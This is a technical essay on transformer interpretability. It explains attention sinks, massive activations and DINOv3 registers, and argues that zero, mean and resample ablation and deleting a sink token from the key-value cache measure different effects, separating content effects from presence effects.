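# What ablating an attention-sink token measures

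## Attention sinks, massive activations and the ways to ablate them

Ablation is a standard way to find out what a part of a neural network does. Researchers replace the part's output, run the network, and measure how much worse it performs. The result can depend heavily on the replacement. DINOv3, an image model from Meta, has four extra tokens called registers alongside the tokens that represent pieces of the image. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, set the registers of a small DINOv3 to zero, and its accuracy at sorting photographs into 1,000 classes fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. When they set the registers to their average values instead, accuracy was 62.1%.

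Taken alone, the drop suggests that the network cannot work without its registers, but the second result suggests that their contents hardly matter. Language models show the same pattern at the tokens that receive most of the attention. Understanding how both results can be true requires a rough idea of what a transformer computes.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models and many image models, reads its input as a sequence of tokens: word fragments in a language model, square patches of the picture in a vision transformer. Each token has a hidden state, a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a stack of blocks revises these vectors one after another. In most current models a block computes an update and adds it to the old state:

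$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)).$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A large number that one block adds to the stream stays there until a later block adds its negative.

Norm stands for a normalisation step, usually LayerNorm or its simpler relative RMSNorm. RMSNorm rescales a vector of $d$ numbers to a fixed length,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

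so it keeps the direction of the state and discards its size. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries first. Both usually apply a learned scale afterwards, and LayerNorm usually a learned shift as well.

Some blocks (the feed-forward ones) work on each token separately. Tokens exchange information only in the attention blocks, each of which contains several heads working in parallel. A head multiplies every normalised state by three learned matrices and gets a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for each token. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

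$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})},$$

and the head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of values, $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. The fraction is the softmax function. It makes all the weights positive and forces them to sum to one. In a language model the sums run only over token $i$ and the tokens before it, so the first token can attend to nothing but itself, while every later token can attend to the first. Vision transformers have no such restriction. They often do have a class token, whose final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

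### Sinks, massive activations and registers

Many trained transformers put a large part of their attention on very few tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama-2-7B, above its bottom two layers, attends heavily to the first token whether or not it is relevant, and names such tokens attention sinks. The paper's explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one even when nothing in the context bears on the current token, so the surplus goes to the first tokens, which nearly every later position can attend to during training.

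In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measure the share of heads that have a sink. They count a head if the first token receives more than 0.3 of its attention on average, a working threshold that they know of no principled way to choose. On ordinary text the share is 99% in LLaMA3-8B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Feeding LLaMA3-8B random tokens lowers it only to 91%, so the text does not have to make sense for a sink to form. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, goes to the marker that opens the text.

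An attention sink is usually defined as a token that gets a lot of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses this definition, which includes the separator tokens in BERT, an older language model, and patches of plain background in vision transformers. Attention is easy to measure, but it is much harder to measure how much information a token carries, which is partly what ablation experiments are supposed to establish.

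Sink tokens also tend to have a few extremely large values in their hidden states. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found single values above 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, at a layer where the median magnitude was 0.2. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in one layer's states for a short sentence meet this definition. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They also barely change from text to text. The largest one in LLaMA2-13B averages −1,277.5 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1% of the mean's magnitude.

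Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values to one or two early blocks, which add them to the residual stream in a single step. The values persist through the middle of the network until a few late blocks cancel them by adding their opposites. A token's position triggers them far more than its meaning does. In the seven Llama and Qwen models they probed, over 98% of vocabulary tokens produce massive activations when placed first. This is because the first token attends only to itself, so its attention weights are always the same and, for that token, an attention block reduces to the same linear map in every text.

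Normalisation connects the large values to the attention. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, two of them 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest around 0.2. Its length is about 3,000, so RMSNorm multiplies every entry by 64/3,000. The two large entries become about 55 and 32, and the others about 0.004, whereas an ordinary token's entries end up near 1. Two tokens with these large entries therefore have nearly the same normalised vector, and so nearly the same key, even if their meanings are quite different. Training can then align a head's queries with that key. Gu and colleagues' measurements in LLaMA3-8B are consistent with this. The first token's hidden state is far longer than the others, but its keys and values are shorter than average. It receives high attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

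Registers arose separately, from an investigation of artifacts in the attention maps of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3 (Darcet et al., 2023, *Vision Transformers Need Registers*). About 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens had roughly ten times the usual norm, mostly on patches of uniform background. A linear classifier could recover a patch's position from these tokens only 22.8% of the time, against 41.7% for normal tokens. But on a benchmark of aircraft photographs, classifying the image from a single high-norm token gave 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% for a normal token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They therefore added register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that belong to no image region and that the model discards at the output. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patches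 disappeared.

In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in only one register, which also received most of the class token's attention. They argued that registers act as fixed biases that do not depend on the image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gives some support to this view, since it mimics registers in trained models by editing the few neurons that create the high-norm tokens, without retraining. Registers act as sinks to varying degrees. In the small DINOv3 model that Parodi and colleagues studied, the four registers together receive 29.1% of the class token's attention in the last layer. This is a large share for four of about two hundred tokens, but far less than the first token receives in a large language model.

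Researchers disagree about how closely sinks and massive activations are linked. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) treats sinks as a downstream consequence of massive activations. In its account, the first token's representation collapses when the massive activations appear, and the sinks emerge in later layers. The timings in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) are compatible with this. Massive activations precede the sink by two layers in GPT-2 and by one in Pythia, coincide with it in Llama, and never come later, although the same work finds that the causal link depends on the architecture. But timing in trained models cannot show that a sink requires massive activations, and a model trained by Sun, Canziani and colleagues apparently forms sinks without them. Adding a normalisation step cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520 but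 barely changed the share of sink heads, which was 44.7% with the extra step and 46.0% without it. Massive activations therefore seem to be the usual way sinks form in standard architectures, but not a necessary one. Zeroing the massive values and zeroing the whole sink token are thus different experiments, even when they target the same token.

Sun, Chen and colleagues describe sinks as an implicit bias term, through which a head adds nearly the same vector to every token. Barbero and colleagues describe them as a way for a head to do nothing, because attention to a token with a very short value vector adds almost nothing to the output. They also argue that these idle heads limit the mixing between tokens, which would otherwise make the tokens' states too similar in deep networks with long inputs.

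One head in Gemma 7B illustrates the idle state. It responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, whose value vector has the smallest norm in the sequence. The accounts disagree somewhat about whether a sink contributes a constant vector or almost nothing, but on either account its contribution should hardly depend on the input.

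### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The activation under study has the value $a(x)$ when the model runs on input $x$. Zero ablation replaces this value with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the activation's average over some dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with $a(x')$, the value the model computed on another input $x'$.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for the network. They generally recommend taking the replacement from a carefully chosen second prompt. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but keep the language and the form of the sentence, so any effect on the output relates to the landmark. Zeros would disturb all three at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*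 (2026) also calls zero an arbitrary value. Its main experiments use zero ablation, but it repeats them with means as a check. It also mentions optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage.

The difference between zero and mean comes down to simple arithmetic, which *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) sets out for attention heads. Split the activation into its average and the deviation from it:

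$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. For massive activations, $\mu$ is enormous and $\delta(x)$ is small. Zeroing the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B changes it by nearly 1,300, while setting it to its mean typically changes it by about 15. Mean ablation may therefore be harmless either because the network doesn't use the variation or because there was hardly any variation to remove. Telling these apart requires separately measuring how far the replacement moved the network's internal states.

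There is also a practical argument for zero ablation. In the preliminary runs for *Thinking Sparks!*, the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal". This is a modest and reasonable claim for a head, because a head's output is one term in a sum.

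Zeroing a token's state does not remove the token from the sequence. In a model with RMSNorm and no bias terms, a zeroed state has a zero key and a zero value. Its score against every query is 0, so it still contributes $\exp(0)=1$ to the softmax denominator and receives some attention. Deleting the token would remove that term. Xiao and colleagues note that a softmax with an extra 1 in its denominator is equivalent to starting the sequence with a token whose key and value are all zeros. If normalisation includes a learned shift, as standard LayerNorm does, it maps a zeroed state to a fixed vector that is generally not zero, so the token's key and value are generally not zero either.

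Zeroing only the massive values has a different effect. In the state of 4,096 numbers above, setting the two large entries to zero shrinks the length from about 3,000 to about 13. After RMSNorm, the remaining entries are then around 1 instead of 0.004, so editing two numbers changes all 4,096 that the next block receives.

### What the contrast measures

All of these experiments estimate one kind of quantity. Let $L$ be any measure of error and $r$ the replacement value. The effect of the ablation is

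$$\Delta(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, do(a=r))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(x)\big],$$

where $do(a=r)$, a notation from the study of causation, means that the experimenter forces the activation to $r$ whatever the input would have produced. In resample ablation $r$ varies, and the first average runs over the other inputs too.

The effect of zeroing then splits into two parts. Let $\tilde r$ be a typical state of the same token:

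$$\Delta(0) = \Delta(\tilde r) + \big[\Delta(0) - \Delta(\tilde r)\big].$$

The first term is the content effect, the change in $L$ when the token's state is replaced with a typical state that does not belong to this input. The bracket is the presence effect, the further change when that typical state is replaced with zeros. If we use the average state as the typical state and the percentage of misclassified images as $L$, the DINOv3 figures give a content effect of −0.1 points and a presence effect of 36.7 points, which add up to the 36.6-point drop in accuracy.

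The interventions caused all of these differences. A trained network is deterministic, so its output depends only on the weights, the input and $r$, and no hidden factor can have produced the difference, as one might in an observational study of patients. Writing zeros into the registers lowers the score by 36.6 points, while writing averages into them doesn't lower it at all. The dispute is over which $r$ answers the researcher's question, and whether we can learn anything from the result about how the network works when nobody intervenes.

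Replacing activations with zeros can push the network off-distribution, into an internal state unlike any it reaches on ordinary inputs. The later blocks were not trained to handle such a state, so part of the damage may come from their mishandling it rather than from losing what the token supplied. Parodi and colleagues compare this to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to one piece of tissue spreads through connected circuits and makes that piece look more important than it was. Replacements taken from real activations can also mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a result by Makelov and colleagues in which overwriting part of an activation changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that does not normally carry the feature. The MambaVision paper also notes that ablation results depend on the replacement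 value, the error measure and the reference data, and that researchers often don't state these choices.

With sinks, the choice of $r$ can decide the whole result, so researchers have to settle what they are asking before they choose it. Measuring what the registers carry about a particular photograph requires an $r$ taken from other photographs. If the question is whether the network could run without registers, $r$ has to represent absence. Zero is one candidate, and another option is to remove the token from the sequence so that the softmax has no term for it.

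## Deleting the first tokens from a language model's cache

The belief that language models need their attention sinks comes from an experiment that removed those tokens entirely. Xiao and colleagues wanted chatbots to handle very long conversations with a fixed amount of memory. Discarding the oldest text saves memory, but some models' performance collapsed as soon as the first few tokens were gone.

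### The key-value cache

A language model generates one token at a time. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of the earlier text don't change as the text grows. The software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache, which grows with every token. Window attention caps the cache by keeping only the most recent tokens, say 1,024, and evicting the oldest as each new one arrives. An evicted token no longer contributes a term to the softmax or a value to the weighted sum.

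Xiao and colleagues measured the damage as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158.07 when the cache held only the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones. In the first case, perplexity surged when the text outgrew the cache and the first tokens dropped out.

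Deleting the first tokens also hurts question answering. The chat version of Llama-2-70B answered 91.29% of a set of easy science questions correctly when given them one at a time. On a continuous stream of the same questions, it got 0.12% right with window attention, and 91.37% when the cache also kept the first four tokens.

Other models suffered much less. These are the perplexities on 400,000 tokens of books, by the number of first tokens kept in a cache of fixed size:

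| Model | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Eviction multiplies Llama-2-7B's perplexity by 350 but raises Falcon-7B's by less than half. People usually quote the Llama-2 result, and it is the extreme case. Llama-2-7B is also the only one of the four that needs more than one token for a full recovery. Xiao and colleagues put this down to its training data. The developers added an opening marker to each paragraph before cutting the text into chunks, so a more or less random token came first in most chunks, and the model learned to spread the role over several positions. (The same paper also pretrains small models with a dedicated sink token, which then suffices on its own.)

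### Which tokens the model needs

The model does not need the opening words of the book to keep perplexity low. Xiao and colleagues used a slower method as their reference, which also discards the old text but recomputes the keys and values of everything in the window from scratch for each new token. The book's first tokens are gone, as in window attention, but perplexity stays almost as low as when the cache keeps them.

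The likely reason is that the model processes the oldest token in a recomputed window first, so that token becomes a sink. In window attention, the oldest remaining token still has the keys and values that the model computed when the token was in the middle of the text, so it cannot act as a sink. If so, the model needs some token that it has processed as a first token, and it hardly matters which.

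The newline test supports the same conclusion. Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with four newline tokens and again kept them in the cache with the 1,020 most recent ones. Llama-2-13B's perplexity was 5.60, compared with 5.40 for the original tokens. This is an early replacement control, although the paper doesn't call it one. The model processes the newlines normally, so it produces their keys and values itself at those positions.

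The logarithms of these perplexities are average losses, so the same split into content and presence effects applies. Replacing the words with newlines raises the loss by 0.04, and evicting the newlines raises it by another 6.83, so nearly all of the damage from eviction is a presence effect.

The small effect of content is less surprising given that, for most of the book, the four tokens lay thousands of tokens back, where even an informative word would have done little to help predict the next token. The newline is also not a neutral replacement, since LLaMA2-7B has massive activations on the first full stop or line break of a text as well. The test therefore shows only that one kind of sink can replace another. Almost any other token would probably have worked, since nearly all of them produce massive activations when placed first, but a test that used only newlines can't establish that.

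The streaming method numbers tokens by their position in the cache rather than in the book. The four kept tokens are therefore always numbered as if they came directly before the window, however long the book gets. Only their keys and values still come from the start of the text.

### Deleting a token and zeroing its value

Eviction does two things to an attention head at once. Suppose that a head gives the sink a weight of 0.9 and shares the remaining 0.1 among the other tokens. Let $v_0$ be the sink's value vector and $\bar v$ the weighted average of the other tokens' values, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. The head's output is

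$$o = 0.9\,v_0 + 0.1\,\bar v.$$

If we delete the sink, the remaining weights must sum to one again, so each of them grows tenfold and the output becomes $\bar v$. If we instead set $v_0$ to zero and keep the key, the sink still takes 0.9 of the attention, the other weights don't change, and the output becomes $0.1\,\bar v$.

If the sink's value is very short, as it often is, zeroing it should change the output very little, while deleting the token makes the output about ten times as large. Suppose the sink's value is 5% as long as $\bar v$ and points in the opposite direction. In units of $\bar v$'s length, the output is 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055 when the sink is intact, 0.1 when we zero its value, and 1 when we delete the token.

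Deleting a sink with weight $a$ multiplies the other weights by $1/(1-a)$. This factor is 2 at a weight of 0.5 and 100 at 0.99, so deletion most amplifies the heads that were closest to idle. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, call $1-a$ an implicit gate because it scales the other tokens' contribution to the output by an amount that depends on the head and the token. Deletion sets every gate to 1. Zeroing the sink's value leaves the gates unchanged and removes only the vector $a\,v_0$ from the output. Zeroing the whole hidden state, as in the previous section, changes the key as well as the value.

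Researchers describe both interventions as removing the sink. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write of "deleting" sink tokens and cite Xiao and colleagues on the resulting harm, but their own procedure sets value vectors to zero. We can't predict from the eviction results how much damage that would do, since most of the damage in Llama-2 could come from the gates. Xiao and colleagues explain the damage the same way: without the first tokens, the softmax loses a large part of its denominator, which shifts the attention weights far from their usual distribution.

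### What happens when only the value goes

Cunningham and Cirone start from the observation that attention weights exaggerate how much a token matters. They propose to measure a token's share of a head's output by

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j),$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The shares add up to one, and a token that pulls against the output has a negative share. In LLaMA-3.1-8B the first token gets 70.8% of the attention on average but makes up only 14.2% of the output of an attention layer. (The paper's table has exactly the same figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

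The paper's main experiment multiplies the first token's value vector by a factor between 1 and 0 in layers 2 to 30 of this model, the layers that have sinks. The results are averages over 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rises steadily as the factor falls. The paper plots this rise but doesn't state its size, so it is hard to compare with the thousandfold increase from eviction.

Cunningham and Cirone conclude that sinks actively suppress information. They argue that shrinking a sink's value vector should hardly matter if the sink were only a place to put spare attention. In their geometrical account, ordinary tokens' value vectors share a common direction, with an average cosine of about 0.2 between them, while the sink's value vector has a cosine of about −0.2 with the others. Many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens would add up to a drift in the common direction,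 and the sink's value vector cancels some of it.

The perplexity curve is good evidence that the sink's value affects the predictions. The evidence for suppression is weaker. One argument in the paper is that a head's output is shortest when the sink gets somewhat less than all of the attention. The paper models the squared length as

$$\lVert o\rVert^2 \approx a^2\lVert \tilde v_0\rVert^2 + 2a(1-a)\,g + (1-a)^2\kappa^2,$$

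where $\kappa$ is the typical length of the other tokens' contribution and $g$ its inner product with the sink's value. A negative $g$ does put the minimum below $a=1$. But so does $g=0$, where the sink's value is at right angles to the rest and opposes nothing. The minimum then lies at $\kappa^2/(\kappa^2+\lVert\tilde v_0\rVert^2)$, which is still less than one.

Another argument is that, once the sink's value is set to zero, the outputs of nearly idle heads all fall inside the cone that contains 90% of the ordinary value vectors. This is almost guaranteed mathematically, because the remaining output is a weighted average of those vectors. The rise in perplexity also fits the older view of Sun, Chen and colleagues that a sink supplies a constant bias. Later layers trained with that bias would do worse without it, whatever its direction. Replacing the sink's value with a vector of the same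 length at right angles to the ordinary value vectors would help distinguish the two accounts.

The usual replacement controls would change nothing in this model. Llama texts open with a fixed beginning-of-sequence token that attends only to itself, so its state in every layer is the same whatever text follows. Mean ablation would replace that state with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation would replace it with its value from another text, but both values equal the original. The content effect is therefore exactly zero, and the intervention measures only a presence effect, which is the effect of losing a constant.

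Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value in two Qwen3 models and drew the opposite conclusion. They made the change after the model had filled its cache, so the other tokens' stored states had been computed by the unmodified model. The average score over nine benchmarks fell from 66.91 to 65.90 in Qwen3-14B and from 70.36 to 64.10 in Qwen3-8B. They call these drops negligible, which is hard to accept for the smaller model. Its accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, fell from 75.42% to 50.27%, losing about half of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on grade-school mathematics hardly changed (87.64% before, 87.57% after).

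When Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value only in heads that give that token more than 75% of their attention on average, Qwen3-8B scored 75.46% on MMLU and 70.38 overall, slightly better than the intact model. The model doesn't seem to need that value for these tasks in the heads where the sink is strongest. The harm from zeroing it more broadly came from heads that attend to the first token less.

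It is unclear what those heads get from the first token. Qwen models have no beginning-of-sequence token, so the first token is whatever opens the prompt. Its value might carry some ordinary information, or it might equally supply a constant that the heads rely on. Swapping in the value from a prompt with a different first token would test this. The same swap would not work as a test in Llama, because its first token is the same in every prompt and so is the value.

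These results contradict Cunningham and Cirone less than the two conclusions suggest. Perplexity can change when a model's probabilities shift, even if its chosen answers on a benchmark stay the same. The experiments also use different models and different sets of heads. Neither experiment shows that a model could work without the token itself, because both leave the sink's key in place and the gates working.

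### Leaving out the beginning-of-sequence token

One can also remove the opening token from the text before the model processes it. Unlike eviction, this makes the model compute every state with a different token in first position. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, did this with Llama and Mistral models on 1,024 web texts of up to 64 tokens. They counted sink heads using Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3.

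| Model | Sink heads, token kept | Sink heads, token omitted | Loss, token kept | Loss, token omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 2.44 | 2.39 |

In the Llama models, the first word of the text becomes the sink when the beginning-of-sequence token is removed. The missing sinks are nearly all in the bottom two layers. Excluding those layers, the share in Llama-3.1-8B is 95.39% with the beginning-of-sequence token and 95.35% without it. Peng and colleagues attribute the first word's new role to the causal mask. The first token's attention output is its own value, while every later token's output is an average over several values, which tends to be shorter. In the bottom layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the output's length is 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at position 64. The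 early feed-forward blocks then amplify this difference into the large, nearly constant state described earlier.

The loss still rises by 0.13 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is about a 14% increase in perplexity. Some of this may come from losing the content of the real word that becomes the sink. The large common component overwhelms whatever the state held about that word, and the first word can matter in a text of 64 tokens. If so, the beginning-of-sequence token is useful mainly because no content is lost when it becomes the sink.

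*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separates the effect of the token from that of its position by swapping the beginning-of-sequence token with the 16th token. In Llama-2-7B, the share of heads with a sink at the 16th position rises from almost zero to 76%, so the token draws attention even when it isn't first. The first position, which now holds an ordinary token, still has a sink in 92% of heads, compared with 93% before the swap. At least in this model, either the token or the first position is enough to produce a sink.

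Position may matter only because, in ordinary use, the first token is the only one whose attention output isn't mixed with information from earlier tokens. Peng and colleagues cite experiments by Li and colleagues in which blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything earlier was enough to turn it into a sink.

In Mistral, by contrast, leaving out the token nearly eliminates the sink at the first position, and the loss falls slightly. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding attention window. They argue that the first token soon drops out of the window during training, so the model never learns to form a sink from position alone. The measurement covers only the first position, so other tokens may have partly replaced it as sinks, and the text was only 64 tokens long. Even so, nearly nine in ten heads had a sink at the first position with the token present,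 and the model did no worse without it, which suggests that a large share of attention is a poor guide to how much a model needs a token.

Training can also produce the reverse. Barbero and colleagues trained language models of about 120 million parameters in several ways and tested them with and without the beginning-of-sequence token. When the token had always come first in training, omitting it cut the share of sink heads from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). When the token had only marked the start of each document, so that many training sequences began mid-document, omitting it cut the share from 83.33% to 50.24% and raised the loss only from 2.67 to 2.68.

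The catastrophic result looks much like StreamingLLM's, but it shows only that a model which has never seen a text begin with any other token doesn't learn to make a sink from another one. It doesn't show that sinks in general depend on this token. Peng and colleagues say that Llama recovers by forming a substitute sink, which it can do because its beginning-of-sequence token stayed visible throughout training, but the same was true of the small models that collapsed. Exposure to texts that open with other tokens seems a better explanation, and it would fit Xiao and colleagues' account of how Llama-2's training text was cut up. However, the models also differ in size by a factor of more than sixty, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of size.

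## Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Omitting the beginning-of-sequence token changes every state in the model, so it cannot show which property of the sink the model relied on. LLaMA2-7B allows a much smaller edit, because a layer's output for a typical text contains only four massive activations. In 2024, Sun and colleagues overwrote only those four values, and later studies have copied their design.

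### Editing four numbers

Sun and colleagues set the massive activations either to zero or to their averages over 100 texts from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. They did this once, at the layer where the massive activations first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the remaining layers run as usual.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText perplexity | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
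|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The zeroed models do no better than guessing, which would score about 40% because three of the five tasks offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. The infinite perplexity is probably a numerical overflow, since Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) got 8,977 when they repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-7B in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Almost the whole effect of zeroing is a presence effect, as defined earlier.

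Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, input-independent constants that the network needs. A GPT-2 they trained with explicit attention biases developed no massive activations, which fits this reading.

As a control, zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did not reduce performance. This rules out the possibility that zeroing any four activations at this point breaks the model. But the control changes each activation by only about 0.2, the median magnitude, while the main experiment changes one of them by more than 2,500. A closer control would introduce an equally large error into other coordinates of the same token.

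### How far each replacement moves the state

The reported spreads show how unequal the two interventions are. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, so zero lies about 18 standard deviations from the mean. For LLaMA2-13B, where the largest value has a magnitude of 1,277.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6, the distance is about 87. Setting a value to its mean typically moves it by one standard deviation or less. (The paper's text calls these spreads standard deviations, but a caption calls them variances. If they were variances, zero would be more than 200 standard deviations away in both models.)

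Replacing the values with their means may disturb the model even less. In LLaMA2-7B the second-largest value averages −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0, so, like the largest value, it varies by 5.5% of its size. We would expect this if the two values grew and shrank together from text to text. Replacing both with their means would then change the state's length but hardly its direction, and RMSNorm removes differences in length before the next block uses the state. The matching percentages don't prove this, because they don't show whether the two values are high in the same texts.

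Zeroing a massive activation removes a constant that later layers may use, for instance to find the token that idle heads attend to. It also puts the network in a state it never reached in training. Sun and colleagues' design cannot show how much of the damage comes from each effect.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between deleting information about the input and "spoofing" the later computation by inserting information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the network. They reason that all constant replacements delete the same information, so any damage beyond that of the least harmful constant must come from spoofing. Setting massive activations to their mean does almost no damage, so by this reasoning nearly all the damage from setting them to zero comes from spoofing.

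That result is unusual. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 on a name-completion task. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did only a third as much damage as replacing it with the mean, and a ninth as much as replacing it with zero. So for most components, using the mean also does a good deal of avoidable damage.

Their accounting has no separate category for a constant that later layers need. If a head uses the massive values to locate the sink, zeroing them deletes no information about the text, so the damage counts as spoofing even though the head has lost something it used. Classifying the damage as spoofing therefore doesn't show whether the constant had a function.

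Scaling the massive values by intermediate factors would show where the damage begins. Split the token's state into the massive part $m$ and the rest $\rho$, and multiply $m$ by a factor $s$. If the two parts are at right angles, the angle between the new state and $m$ is

$$\theta(s) = \arctan\frac{\lVert\rho\rVert}{s\,\lVert m\rVert}.$$

In the earlier example of a state with 4,096 entries, $\lVert m\rVert$ is about 3,000 and $\lVert\rho\rVert$ is about 13. The angle is 0.25° in the intact state, 0.5° when the massive values are halved, 2.5° when they are scaled to a tenth, and 23° when they are scaled to a hundredth. RMSNorm preserves only the state's direction, so halving the massive values should barely change the input to the next block, even though it moves the largest value by nine standard deviations. Distance in standard deviations is therefore a poor measure of how disruptive an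 edit is. The attention pattern should break down only when the scaling factor falls to around a hundredth. Moderate scaling might still do harm near the output, where the blocks that cancel the massive values would overshoot.

The nearest experiment clips the values instead of scaling them. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) clipped the largest value on the first token of Pythia 410M to a range of varying width. Sinks generally weakened as the range narrowed, though less predictably than other properties of the hidden states changed. They measured attention and the geometry of the hidden states, so their results don't show whether perplexity rises along the same curve. Cunningham and Cirone did find a steady rise in perplexity, but that doesn't settle this because they shrank the sink's value vector. The model computes that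 vector after normalisation, so its length affects the output directly.

### Why replacing the first token's state can have no effect

The usual replacement controls change nothing in Llama when every text opens with the same token, as the previous section noted. The same is true of any causal model. Since the first token attends only to itself, each block computes its new state from its old state alone, so after $\ell$ blocks

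$$h_0^{(\ell)} = G_\ell(x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is the first token and $G_\ell$ depends only on the model's weights. Two inputs with the same first token therefore share this state, and $\Delta(r)=0$ apart from rounding errors.

This follows from the architecture, so it would also be true of an untrained model. A null result from such a swap is therefore not evidence that the model ignores the sink's content.

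Sun and colleagues avoided this problem because they left out the beginning-of-sequence token in their main experiments and each text began with a different piece of ordinary text. The argument still changes how to interpret their standard deviations. In LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations occur only on the first token, so the other 4,095 tokens of each text cannot have influenced them. The standard deviation of 14.6 therefore describes variation among at most 100 different first tokens. For this model, the experiment shows that the massive values are nearly the same whichever token comes first.

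The first token's identity makes a small difference in some models. Owen and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-3-12B with and without the beginning-of-sequence token. With the token, setting the massive activations to their means left WikiText perplexity at 5.49. Without it, the same replacement raised perplexity from 14.35 to 14.91. In Gemma-3-4B without the token, perplexity rose from 8.47 to 9.00. These content effects are far smaller than the effect of zeroing the activations in the 4B model, which raised perplexity to 266.79.

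The argument also fails for any later token, including the full stop that carries two of the four massive values in LLaMA2-7B, and for vision transformers, where every token attends to every other. Sun and colleagues tested one such vision transformer, CLIP ViT-L, which is trained to match images with captions. Its massive activations first appear at layer 13, on patches whose position changes from image to image. Setting the two largest to zero at that layer significantly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, while setting them to their means had a negligible effect. Any part of the picture could have influenced those two values, so their constancy is something the model learned. The same paper fixes whole registers at their means in other vision models, with similarly little effect.

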